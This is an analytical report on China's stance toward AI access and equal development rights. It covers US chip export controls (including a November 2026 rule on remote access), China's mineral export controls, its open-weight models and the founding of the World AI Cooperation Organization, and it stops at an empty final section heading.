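# China's official position on exclusion from AI and shared access to its benefits

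## What China asked for in its 2023 initiative and 2024 UN resolution

China's government holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), regardless of its size, strength or social system. It accuses a few countries and companies of controlling the key resources and keeping others out through monopolies, exclusive groups and trade restrictions. Since 2023, Beijing has built up this position in four official steps that differ considerably in legal weight.

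- 18 October 2023: President Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative (the "2023 Initiative") at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It is a declaration by one government and binds nobody.
- 1 July 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution, proposed by China, on AI capacity-building, meaning help that lets a country use and develop AI itself, such as training, infrastructure, data and models. The resolution is not legally binding.
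- 26 July 2025: China releases the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. This is a declaration again, though a more detailed one.
- 16 July 2026: 29 countries sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026). This one is a treaty, and signatories still have to approve it at home. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve, according to EconoTimes in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

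Much of the dispute behind these documents is about chips. Training a large AI model takes a vast number of multiplications, and ordinary processors do them too slowly. AI chips do thousands at once, and developers link many thousands of these chips in a data centre, often for months, to train a single leading model. Running the finished model takes chips too. A country that cannot buy good ones can still build AI, but it needs more time, money and electricity. An export control is a government rule that bans the sale or supply of a technology to certain countries, companies or uses, or requires a licence for it. The United States began to control sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, on national security grounds. The 2023 Initiative came a year later and is hard to understand without knowing about these controls.

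### The paragraph on equality

Most of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) would be acceptable to any Western government. China asks that AI stay under human control, that developers test systems according to their level of risk, and that major powers be careful with military uses. The contentious part is the fourth of the eleven proposals, a five-sentence paragraph in the English text.

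The paragraph opens with mutual respect and then claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, regardless of "social system". "Develop" is the most important word, because a right to develop AI covers building one's own, while a foreign company could satisfy a right to use it by selling subscriptions. "Social system" is diplomatic language for the difference between communist-ruled and capitalist states, so the clause covers China without naming it. It is less clear what others would have to do to respect the right. They might only have to avoid getting in the way, or those who have the technology might have to supply it. The rest of the paragraph mostly supports the first, weaker reading, since China "opposes" obstruction but only "calls for" sharing.

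China wants countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies public "under open-source terms", so that anyone may use and change them. In AI, this often means releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that others can run and adapt it. China does not specify which technologies it means or whether they include the most powerful models.

China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI. Read strictly, this covers only groups formed to obstruct, so it might not cover a club whose members simply do research together. Because the objection is again about development, it would still cover a group of states that let outsiders use its AI freely but stopped them from building their own.

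Last, China opposes "creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain" by way of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A technology monopoly, in Chinese official usage, is a few countries or companies holding key AI resources and keeping others from them. Unilateral coercive measures is UN vocabulary for sanctions and trade restrictions that a state imposes without the Security Council's approval. Neither the United States, nor chips, nor export controls appear by name. That the clause is aimed at the American chip rules is an inference, though an easy one given the dates. (When the Ministry's spokesperson summarised the Initiative on the day of the announcement, the exclusive groups were in the summary and the monopolies and coercive measures were not. It was a short summary, so not much hangs on this.)

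The Initiative closes by calling for developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in governing AI and for richer countries to assist them. It also supports UN discussions on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". The choice of the UN favors China because every state has one vote in the General Assembly and most are developing countries. China has no seat in the G7, the group of rich democracies that was drawing up its own AI principles in the same months.

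### Three demands, made on behalf of two parties

This language contains at least three demands. The first is for a share in the benefits of AI, such as cheaper medicine, better harvests, and income. The second is for freedom to develop, which means being able to buy the inputs and build the technology without being blocked. The third is for a say in the rules. China's phrasing tends to combine them. "Develop and use" covers the first two, and "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in the closing paragraph covers all three.

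A country can share in the benefits of AI without having any part in building or governing it, and the reverse is also possible. A small island state's hospitals might read X-rays with an AI model that a foreign company provides for free. The country benefits, but it has no data centre and no engineers who could build such a model, and nobody consulted it on the rules the company must follow. Its neighbour might vote on every AI resolution at the UN but have clinics without reliable electricity. A benefit promise is a commitment by the builders of advanced AI to give outsiders part of the gains, such as income, access or technology. If it offers only income or access, it meets only China's first demand, for a share in the benefits.

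China objects to US restrictions on what it can buy and who may invest in it. It also claims to speak for developing countries, whose difficulties are mostly different. In the 2024 resolution, the General Assembly identifies the lack of connectivity and skills as "a fundamental challenge" for many of them. Lifting the chip controls would help a Chinese AI company a lot, but it would do very little for a country without a steady power supply, which needs money, training and equipment.

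Chinese diplomats move easily between objecting to China's own exclusion and speaking for developing countries, partly because China counts itself as one. On 1 July 2024 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that China had put forward its resolution because of the widening gap between the developed North and the developing South. At the same session he attacked a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, saying "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions" (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). By May 2025 the emphasis was all on the South. *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Zhang, 2025) quotes Fu promising to protect developing countries' rights to develop and use AI "on an equal footing". In July 2026 Xi likewise presented WAICO as China's answer to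 "the call of the Global South", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (People's Daily, 2026).

None of this makes the claim for developing countries insincere or wrong, and some of those countries make it themselves. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Cuba made all three demands in a UN committee in November 2026, arguing that developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. In the same debate, Zambia raised the more practical concern that nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part in the UN's talks on AI. No change in American chip policy would solve that problem.

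### What survived in the 2024 UN resolution

The United States led the first UN resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the United Nations. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), does not list China among the initial sponsors, but China had joined by the time of adoption, when ABC News counted 123 co-sponsors. China's own resolution followed in July. Fu called the two complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as being about capacity-building.

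China's 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, has much in common with the one drafted by the United States. Both start from a resolve to bridge digital divides "between and within countries", and both include the standard of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and the hope for developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in forums on governing AI. The American text has much more on safeguards, including testing before release, labels for AI-generated content, and privacy, while China's has more on practical help.

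The 2024 resolution centres on help for developing countries. The General Assembly encourages governments, especially those of developed countries and "developing countries in a position to do so" (a description that fits China well), to offer training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. It also calls for more financing and wider access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills, and asks the UN Secretary-General to report on the particular obstacles that developing countries face. The resolution does not cover military AI. Nearly all its operative verbs are soft ("encourages", "calls upon"), and it sets no sums or deadlines.

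Set beside the 2023 Initiative, the resolution looks like this:

| | 2023 Initiative | 2024 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of countries | "equal rights" to develop and use AI | "equal opportunities", while respecting intellectual property |
| Exclusive groups | China opposes them | no mention |
| Technology monopolies | China opposes them | no mention; a general appeal for "fair competition" |
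| Unilateral coercive measures | China opposes them | no mention |
| Open source | a call to release AI technologies publicly | both benefits and risks to consider |
| Sharing technology | a call to share AI knowledge | transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Role of the UN | talks on an institution to govern AI | a central role in development cooperation |

The resolution omits the Initiative's reference to monopolies and does not mention export controls, which the Initiative had addressed only indirectly. It also uses "barriers" to mean obstacles faced by women, people with disabilities, rural communities and other groups, whereas the Initiative used the word for things that block countries from AI. Its phrase "mutually agreed terms", which also appears in the American draft, leaves an owner of technology free to refuse. China could have used other wording common at the UN. In a separate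 General Assembly debate that same day, Nicaragua's delegate condemned unilateral coercive measures by name, according to the UN press release *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*.

Two phrases look like remnants of the harder position. In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In the preamble, it notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI. China regards unilateral sanctions as such actions, so the second phrase may be what remained of the reference to coercive measures after other governments negotiated the text. This is a guess from the wording, but it is consistent with the four rounds of consultations that China Daily describes in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) and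 with the American account. A spokesperson for the US mission said the day after adoption that the negotiations had kept the text in line with the approach Washington set out in March.

The 2024 resolution also left out the initiative's request for a UN institution to govern AI. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. These are a step towards such an institution but still fall well short of one.

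### What consensus proves

The resolution had more than 140 sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning without a vote. The United Nations (2024) record of the draft lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia among the sponsors. China Daily described the adoption as over 140 countries "saying yes", which is slightly inaccurate because 140 is the number of sponsors, and the other members also allowed it to pass.

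The consensus is good evidence that nearly all governments accept, at least in public, that the gap in AI is widening and that richer countries should help close it. It also shows that China could lead a text on AI that its main rival would sponsor. It is much weaker evidence of agreement on any single clause, because governments that join a consensus can keep their reservations, and some announce them. At a later session of the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, Argentina disassociated itself in one statement from every paragraph of the committee's resolutions that did not fit its foreign policy, according to a United Nations transcript.

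The consensus on the resolution is almost no evidence that governments agreed about export controls and investment bans. Washington had announced the Treasury rule on 21 June, ten days before it backed the resolution's call for a non-discriminatory business environment, and evidently saw no conflict between them. Fu immediately disagreed, telling reporters that the American measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. Arab News also reported Fu's warning that they would divide the world over how to govern AI. The two governments took opposite views of what the sentence on the business environment required, which is probably why both could support it.

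A later vote gives some idea of how countries respond when the harder language stays in. In November 2026 Russia brought its own AI draft to the Second Committee. The draft states that AI must not become the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). The committee passed it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions in EconoTimes' count and 42 in Sputnik's. The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because opponents also raised other objections. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy. Russia's sponsorship probably reduced support too. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December.

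## Technology monopoly and China's case against export controls

Chinese officials kept using the harder language that was dropped from the 2024 resolution, and some of it predates the 2023 Initiative. In July 2023, in *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), China's then UN ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country", clearly the United States, of seeking "technological hegemony". He said it was building "exclusive small clubs", obstructing other countries' technological development and putting up artificial barriers.

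Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, made the point more mildly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He said that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources and capabilities. He warned that with "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions", AI would become an "exclusive game" for them, according to *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*, a Bloomberg report reposted by Parwaz Radio. The English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), leaves out the warning.

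### Monopoly, dominance and being ahead

Chinese officials use "technology monopoly" without defining it, but Li's speech gives a good idea of what they mean. He described resources as already concentrated, and monopoly as something that countries might go on to practise. By this account, a country becomes a monopolist when it denies others access to what it has, not when it gets ahead because its engineers and investors have done well.

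Competition law makes a similar distinction. A company is dominant when it can set its prices without worrying much about rivals, which is legal in most countries unless it abuses that position to shut rivals out. China's complaint differs because the US government is doing the excluding. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, has wanted to sell them to China, but the government forbids the sales. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Jensen Huang, who quit as Nvidia's head in November 2026, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls. If a court broke Nvidia into five competing companies, China's complaint would stand, because the ban would apply to all five.

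The term's implications are less clear for a company that keeps its best model's parameters secret but sells access to anyone who pays. China wants such technology shared, and Li did mention companies. Still, it is hard to say that such a company excludes others, unless they want to build AI themselves rather than just use it.

### The argument in steps

Xi's speech at the same conference a year later supplies more of the moral case. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he describes AI as an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom", says that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warns against creating a new "historical injustice". None of these officials lays the argument out in steps, but together their speeches support something like this:

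1. AI is a common good of humanity.
2. A few states control inputs that others need in order to build it.
3. Withholding those inputs blocks development in general and not only military use.
4. So the controls are unjust.

The idea of a common good is the vaguest part. Li said only that AI *should become* an international public good, which is a goal. Xi's phrase is about where AI comes from, and it has some basis, since developers train language models on writing from all over the world. But economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A published open-weight model comes fairly close to this, but a chip does not, because two companies cannot use the same hour of its computing time. So one can accept that the knowledge behind AI belongs to everybody and still deny that anybody has a claim on Nvidia's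 output. China might do better without this premise, since it is asking to buy from a willing seller and an ordinary argument for free trade would be enough to support that.

The claim that a few states control inputs that others need is mostly true. Li acknowledged that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck for China, TechCentral reported. But China can evidently build advanced AI under the controls, so "need" is a little strong. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes the Chinese company Huawei showing off a powerful AI computing system at the July 2026 conference. At the same time, the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it called the world's largest open-source model. The claim is truer of Brazil or Indonesia, which have no company comparable to Huawei.

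As for the third step, the same chips can train a model for discovering drugs and a model for planning air strikes, so a rule that denies a company those chips holds back both. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American law firm's note to clients, similarly presents the controls since 2022 as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier (most advanced) AI "for military and civilian purposes". "Holds back" seems right, though "blocks" is again too strong, given Kimi K3.

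Even so, the conclusion does not yet follow. States restrict trade in many useful goods because some buyers might misuse them, and a control that holds back civilian work could be justified if the danger were great enough and no narrower rule would do. Xi leaves room for this when he calls on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". His objection to overstretching implies that the concept has some proper extent, but he does not say what it is.

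### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. With remote access, a company in Beijing that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips could still use them to train a large model. It could rent several thousand by the hour from a data centre in Malaysia, and its engineers would copy their code and training data onto the rented servers over the internet. They would monitor the training run from Beijing for weeks, restarting whatever crashed, and then download the trained model while the chips stayed in Malaysia. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single hard drive.

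Until November this was generally legal. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Stanciuc mentions Thailand and Malaysia as places where Chinese companies could rent. A Singapore company, Megaspeed, is under suspicion of having sold such access to Chinese customers, as McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports. (BIS now makes claims about the legality of some earlier deals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.)

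BIS does not regulate Malaysian data centres, so the rule restricts the chips instead. Anyone in the world who exports, re-exports or passes on the advanced chips it covers now needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

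"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Developers of leading models use tens of thousands of chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a job between connected sites. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

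The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The stated reason is to prevent diversion, in which a buyer orders chips for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and secretly sends them to China. BIS exempts qualifying recipients with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore expand in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one.

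The US licence requirement for companies in Indonesia and Brazil is better evidence for China's claim about equal rights than anything that has happened to China itself. Both countries had signed the WAICO agreement, and China claims to speak for countries like them. The requirement is not a ban, but their companies must now ask Washington for permission because of what Chinese buyers might do. China can correctly call them bystanders hurt by American controls, though Washington would also be right to reply that Chinese demand for diverted chips put them on the list.

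China's foreign and commerce ministries replied on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country applies its law to people and companies elsewhere. He also accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry objected to American interference in trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted and asked for talks.

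In the remarks state media reported, both spokespeople complained of harm to Chinese interests and global supply chains, but neither named Indonesia or Brazil or mentioned a right to develop AI. The statements were short and quick. Still, China has had few better occasions to defend other countries' right to build AI, and its ministries mostly defended Chinese companies.

### The security case and China's answer

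Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* summarizes Washington's worry that advanced chips could improve China's military systems and erode American technological dominance. An army can use advanced AI to find targets, break into networks and design weapons. Once a Chinese company has a model's parameters on its own servers, no outsider can check who else uses them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects from a small number of factories. If the finished model is the danger, it matters little whether the chips that trained it were in Shanghai or Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, accordingly presents the rule as closing a way around existing controls.

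American officials add that the controls still allow ordinary use. BIS says that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". Chinese companies may still rent several hundred advanced chips at a data centre, enough to run a service for many customers or adapt an existing model. Washington also licenses sales of some weaker chips for non-military use, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). On this view, the controls have very little effect on a hospital in Chengdu that wants software to read its X-rays.

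Xi's line about one country's security is the core of China's answer. If advanced AI matters so much to an army, China has as good a reason to want it as the United States, whose army can buy the same chips freely. China also asked for more than ordinary use. The 2023 Initiative claims a right to develop AI as well as to use it, and several hundred chips are not enough to develop a frontier model. The talk of dominance also helps Beijing's case, because BIS gives "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" as part of its mission, and staying ahead is as much an economic aim as a military one.

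The Chinese and American governments disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. The controls are meant to hold back China's most advanced AI, and they also harm civilian work. The best American defence is that no narrower rule would work. That argument is fairly convincing for chips, since inspecting the hardware does not reveal what a training run is for, but it leaves open whether one state may decide this for everyone else.

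The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent of sorts. It lets five recognised nuclear powers, including China, keep their weapons, while the other members renounce nuclear weapons but retain a right to civilian nuclear energy. So China can accept an arrangement that limits a dangerous technology to a few states. But nearly every state agreed to that treaty, whereas the US Treasury and National Security Council directed the writing of the chip rule.

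### China's own controls on minerals

China has comparable control over some of the materials used in advanced technology. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also restricts exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. Several of its export controls cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

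| Chinese control | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 notice, first clause | bans dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | in force |
| 2024 notice, second clause | bans, in principle, dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 rules | require a licence for each export of seven rare earths | in force |
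| October 2025 rules | add five rare earths, some processing technology and battery materials; extend to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing first paused the October rules after Xi and President Donald Trump met in South Korea in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause on the 2024 ban was about to expire when the dispute over the chip rule began, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen, according to China Money Network, and on 24 November China extended the pause by two months, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. The short extensions preserve the threat of renewed controls while the two governments negotiate.

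The October 2025 rules are the hardest to reconcile with China's complaints. They gave Beijing a say over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad using Chinese rare earths. Guo's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" describes this well. Global Rift points out that the United States has long used the same technique for semiconductors.

China defends its own export controls partly by saying that they are lawful and protect national security. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, argues in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that they safeguard China's security and help prevent wider international instability. In February 2026 the commerce ministry similarly called its controls on Japanese companies "fully justified, reasonable and lawful". The United States defends its controls in the same way. If security can justify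 withholding gallium, it can in principle justify withholding chips, and the dispute is then about how much to withhold and from whom.

The other defence, retaliation, is better. A government can oppose trade barriers and still retaliate against them, provided it targets the country responsible and stops when that country does. The 2024 ban on selling gallium and the other materials to the United States meets these conditions reasonably well. Rules that apply to manufacturers in third countries do not, since those manufacturers have restricted nothing. Separately, the ban on supplying the American military is the sort of narrow military control that China's complaint about overstretching would seem to allow.

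Although this does not make the American controls just, it makes it harder to believe that China objects to withholding technology in principle. It also suggests that China might be slow to share the best chips if it had them.

### Pax Silica and the exclusive group

The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to work with allies and partners on AI supply chains. Ng and Chan list Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among the signatories. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed at the Shanghai conference, sees WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica.

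Zhang spoke before Pax Silica existed, but his phrase "exclusive small clubs" might describe it. It is less clear that the group falls under the 2023 Initiative, where China objected to groups that obstruct other countries from developing AI. Members obstruct nobody if they pay for new mines and refineries to depend less on China, but they do what China condemns if they agree on which countries may not buy chips or the machines that make them. One group could easily do both. Pax Silica is not simply a club of rich countries, since its members include India and the Philippines, and China's own rare-earth controls are a fairly good reason to want other suppliers.

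## What China offers other countries, from training courses to a world AI organization

Chinese officials describe everything China offers other countries in AI as sharing. Other countries can send people to Chinese training courses, use a few Chinese applications, download the many free models that Chinese companies have published, and send delegates to WAICO, an organisation in Shanghai. WAICO is the newest and most formal part of the offer. The offer gives other countries no claim to chips, unpublished models or the income of Chinese AI companies.

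| What China shares | Promise | Position in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places over five years | first year of the pledge | length and content of the courses |
| Applications | weather warnings for 30 countries; centres with six regional groupings | first year of the pledge | help with building such systems |
| Open-weight models | general support for open source | many models already free to download | a guarantee that future models will be free too |
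| Computing power | cooperation on infrastructure | no amount in Xi's 2026 pledges | chips and electricity to run large models |
| Money | general support for developing countries | no sum in Xi's 2026 pledges | a fund or budget |
| Seats | WAICO membership open to every state | 38 founding members | leading AI powers other than China |

### The action plans of 2024 and 2025

In September 2024, less than three months after the UN adopted its resolution, China published the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan covers infrastructure, applications, training, data and safety, and was China's first attempt to turn the resolution's general appeals into its own programme.

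China addresses its 2025 Action Plan to companies and international bodies as well as governments. It calls for more clean power, networks and data centres, and for helping developing countries build AI that suits their own conditions. It also wants better datasets and freer lawful exchange of data across borders, with protection for privacy. Better datasets matter because language models learn from text, and they usually perform worse in languages with few digitised books and websites. China also asks countries that lead in AI to help others with training and joint laboratories. The plan sets no funding amounts or deadlines for these measures.

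In the provision on open source, China calls on developers to share code and technical documents across borders, but only for technology that is not sensitive, and it does not define "sensitive". The 2023 Initiative did not include this limit.

The plan also states that AI *can* be an international public good, which is a modest claim. Published models come close to being public goods in the economists' sense, but places on a training course do not. Officials use the phrase more loosely. When Xi spoke in July 2026 of the public goods China had provided, his examples were all documents or institutions: the UN resolution, the 2024 plan, another initiative and WAICO.

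### Xi's pledges of July 2026

In the same speech Xi made more definite promises, which China is to keep within five years. People from developing countries will get 5,000 places on Chinese AI courses and seminars. That is 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. Some press reports misreported the places as 5,000 research projects, which would have been a far bigger promise. Eight engineers a year could make a real difference to a small country like Lesotho if they learned to adapt and run a model. A fortnight of lectures for officials would do much less, and Xi did not say which kind of training he meant.

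China will also develop "international AI application cooperation centers" with six groupings. Four are regional: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, and CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean. The other two are BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia. The word "application" suggests that the centers will mostly help countries use AI, whereas in 2023 China claimed a right to develop it as well.

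The last promise is to let 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI. Conventional forecasting solves equations for the movement of air and water, usually on a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from decades of records how one day's conditions lead to the next. Once trained, it can produce a forecast in minutes on a few chips, which makes it easy to share. This may well be the most useful of the three promises for ordinary people, because a day's warning of a flood saves lives even in a country with no AI industry. However, countries would not learn how to build such a model just by using MAZU.

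### Free models and the cost of running them

Open-weight models are probably the most valuable thing China shares, and private companies make most of them. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, includes one by Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis. She lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai among the models' developers. She thinks Beijing wants open-weight systems to become the global default, particularly in poorer countries, where price matters more than small gains in performance.

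A health ministry in Kenya, for example, could download a Chinese model, train it further on medical texts in Swahili and run it on its own servers. Nobody in China could read the patients' records or switch the model off. If the ministry subscribed to a closed model instead, its questions would go to the supplier's computers, and the supplier could end the service.

The difficulty is that large models need many chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, so just holding it in memory would take at least 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models run on a single chip but are less capable. Countries with the least computing power therefore get the least from free models, and Xi's pledges don't include any computing power. The ministry could rent servers from a Chinese cloud company, but it would then lose much of the independence that made downloading a model attractive.

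It is also uncertain how long the best Chinese models will stay free. García Herrero points out that a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can copy, so Chinese developers may lack the money to keep up. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the same pressure in the *Forum*, a set of expert comments that Stanford's DigiChina project published after the July 2026 conference. She adds that more powerful models are riskier to release. Still, she takes Xi's support for open source in his speech to mean that China is not ready to give it up, and she expects stricter testing before release.

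In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin notes media reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models. She could not tell whether the discussion came from fear of AI escaping human control or fear of losing know-how to foreigners. Whatever the motive, a rule that stopped Moonshot from publishing a model abroad would be an export control, and China would presumably defend it on the same security grounds it rejects when Washington restricts chip exports. Countries could keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind newer models each year.

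### How WAICO is meant to work

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, the day China released the 2025 Action Plan, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi took up the proposal that November at a summit in South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before July 2026, no country had announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relays Reuters reporting. Then 29 states signed the treaty in one day. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

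Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The organization aims to make AI available to all, narrow the gap between countries, deal with the risks, and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include capacity-building, aligning technical standards, encouraging open source, and matching supply with demand among members. Such matching could connect a Zambian ministry looking for software that detects crop disease with a Chinese or Brazilian company that offers it. None of the functions Magliveras lists requires members to hand over technology.

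A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and they try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could approve a decision. China could not block a decision alone under this rule, though few members would want to outvote the host.

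Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also charge for projects and accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes, so a Chinese cloud company could help fund the organization that finds it customers. The Council elects its own chairperson. In August 2026, however, WAICO was still settling who would run it, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project on Chinese technical standards.

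The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first to do so. Magliveras worries about the low threshold, since WAICO could start work with three members and have little purpose if other states were slow to ratify.

WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls it an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This is a change from the 2023 Initiative, in which China supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. One of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN's own work. Magliveras thinks any rules WAICO adopts could become a starting point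 for the UN, where he sees little of substance happening. WAICO's 38 founding members also hold a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, and Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects them to become a lasting base of support for China's positions there.

### Who has stayed out

SESEC's list of the 37 members in August includes no G7 state, no member of the European Union, and no India. Many other developing countries are also missing, including Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Bangladesh. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population. The share is closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of the members' combined population.

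Some of the absences are weak evidence about the offer's appeal. Magliveras observes that the EU already has its own binding AI law and that WAICO's promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America. India's absence is more of a problem for China, because WAICO claims to answer the call of developing countries and India is the largest of them. India also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

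China does reach some of these governments through APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States, Japan and Canada. APEC leaders commended the APEC AI Initiative when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Because APEC's commitments are not binding, the United States could support the initiative in the same month that it tightened its chip rules. It had similarly backed the UN resolution in 2024 while planning limits on investment.

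### Dependence on Chinese technology

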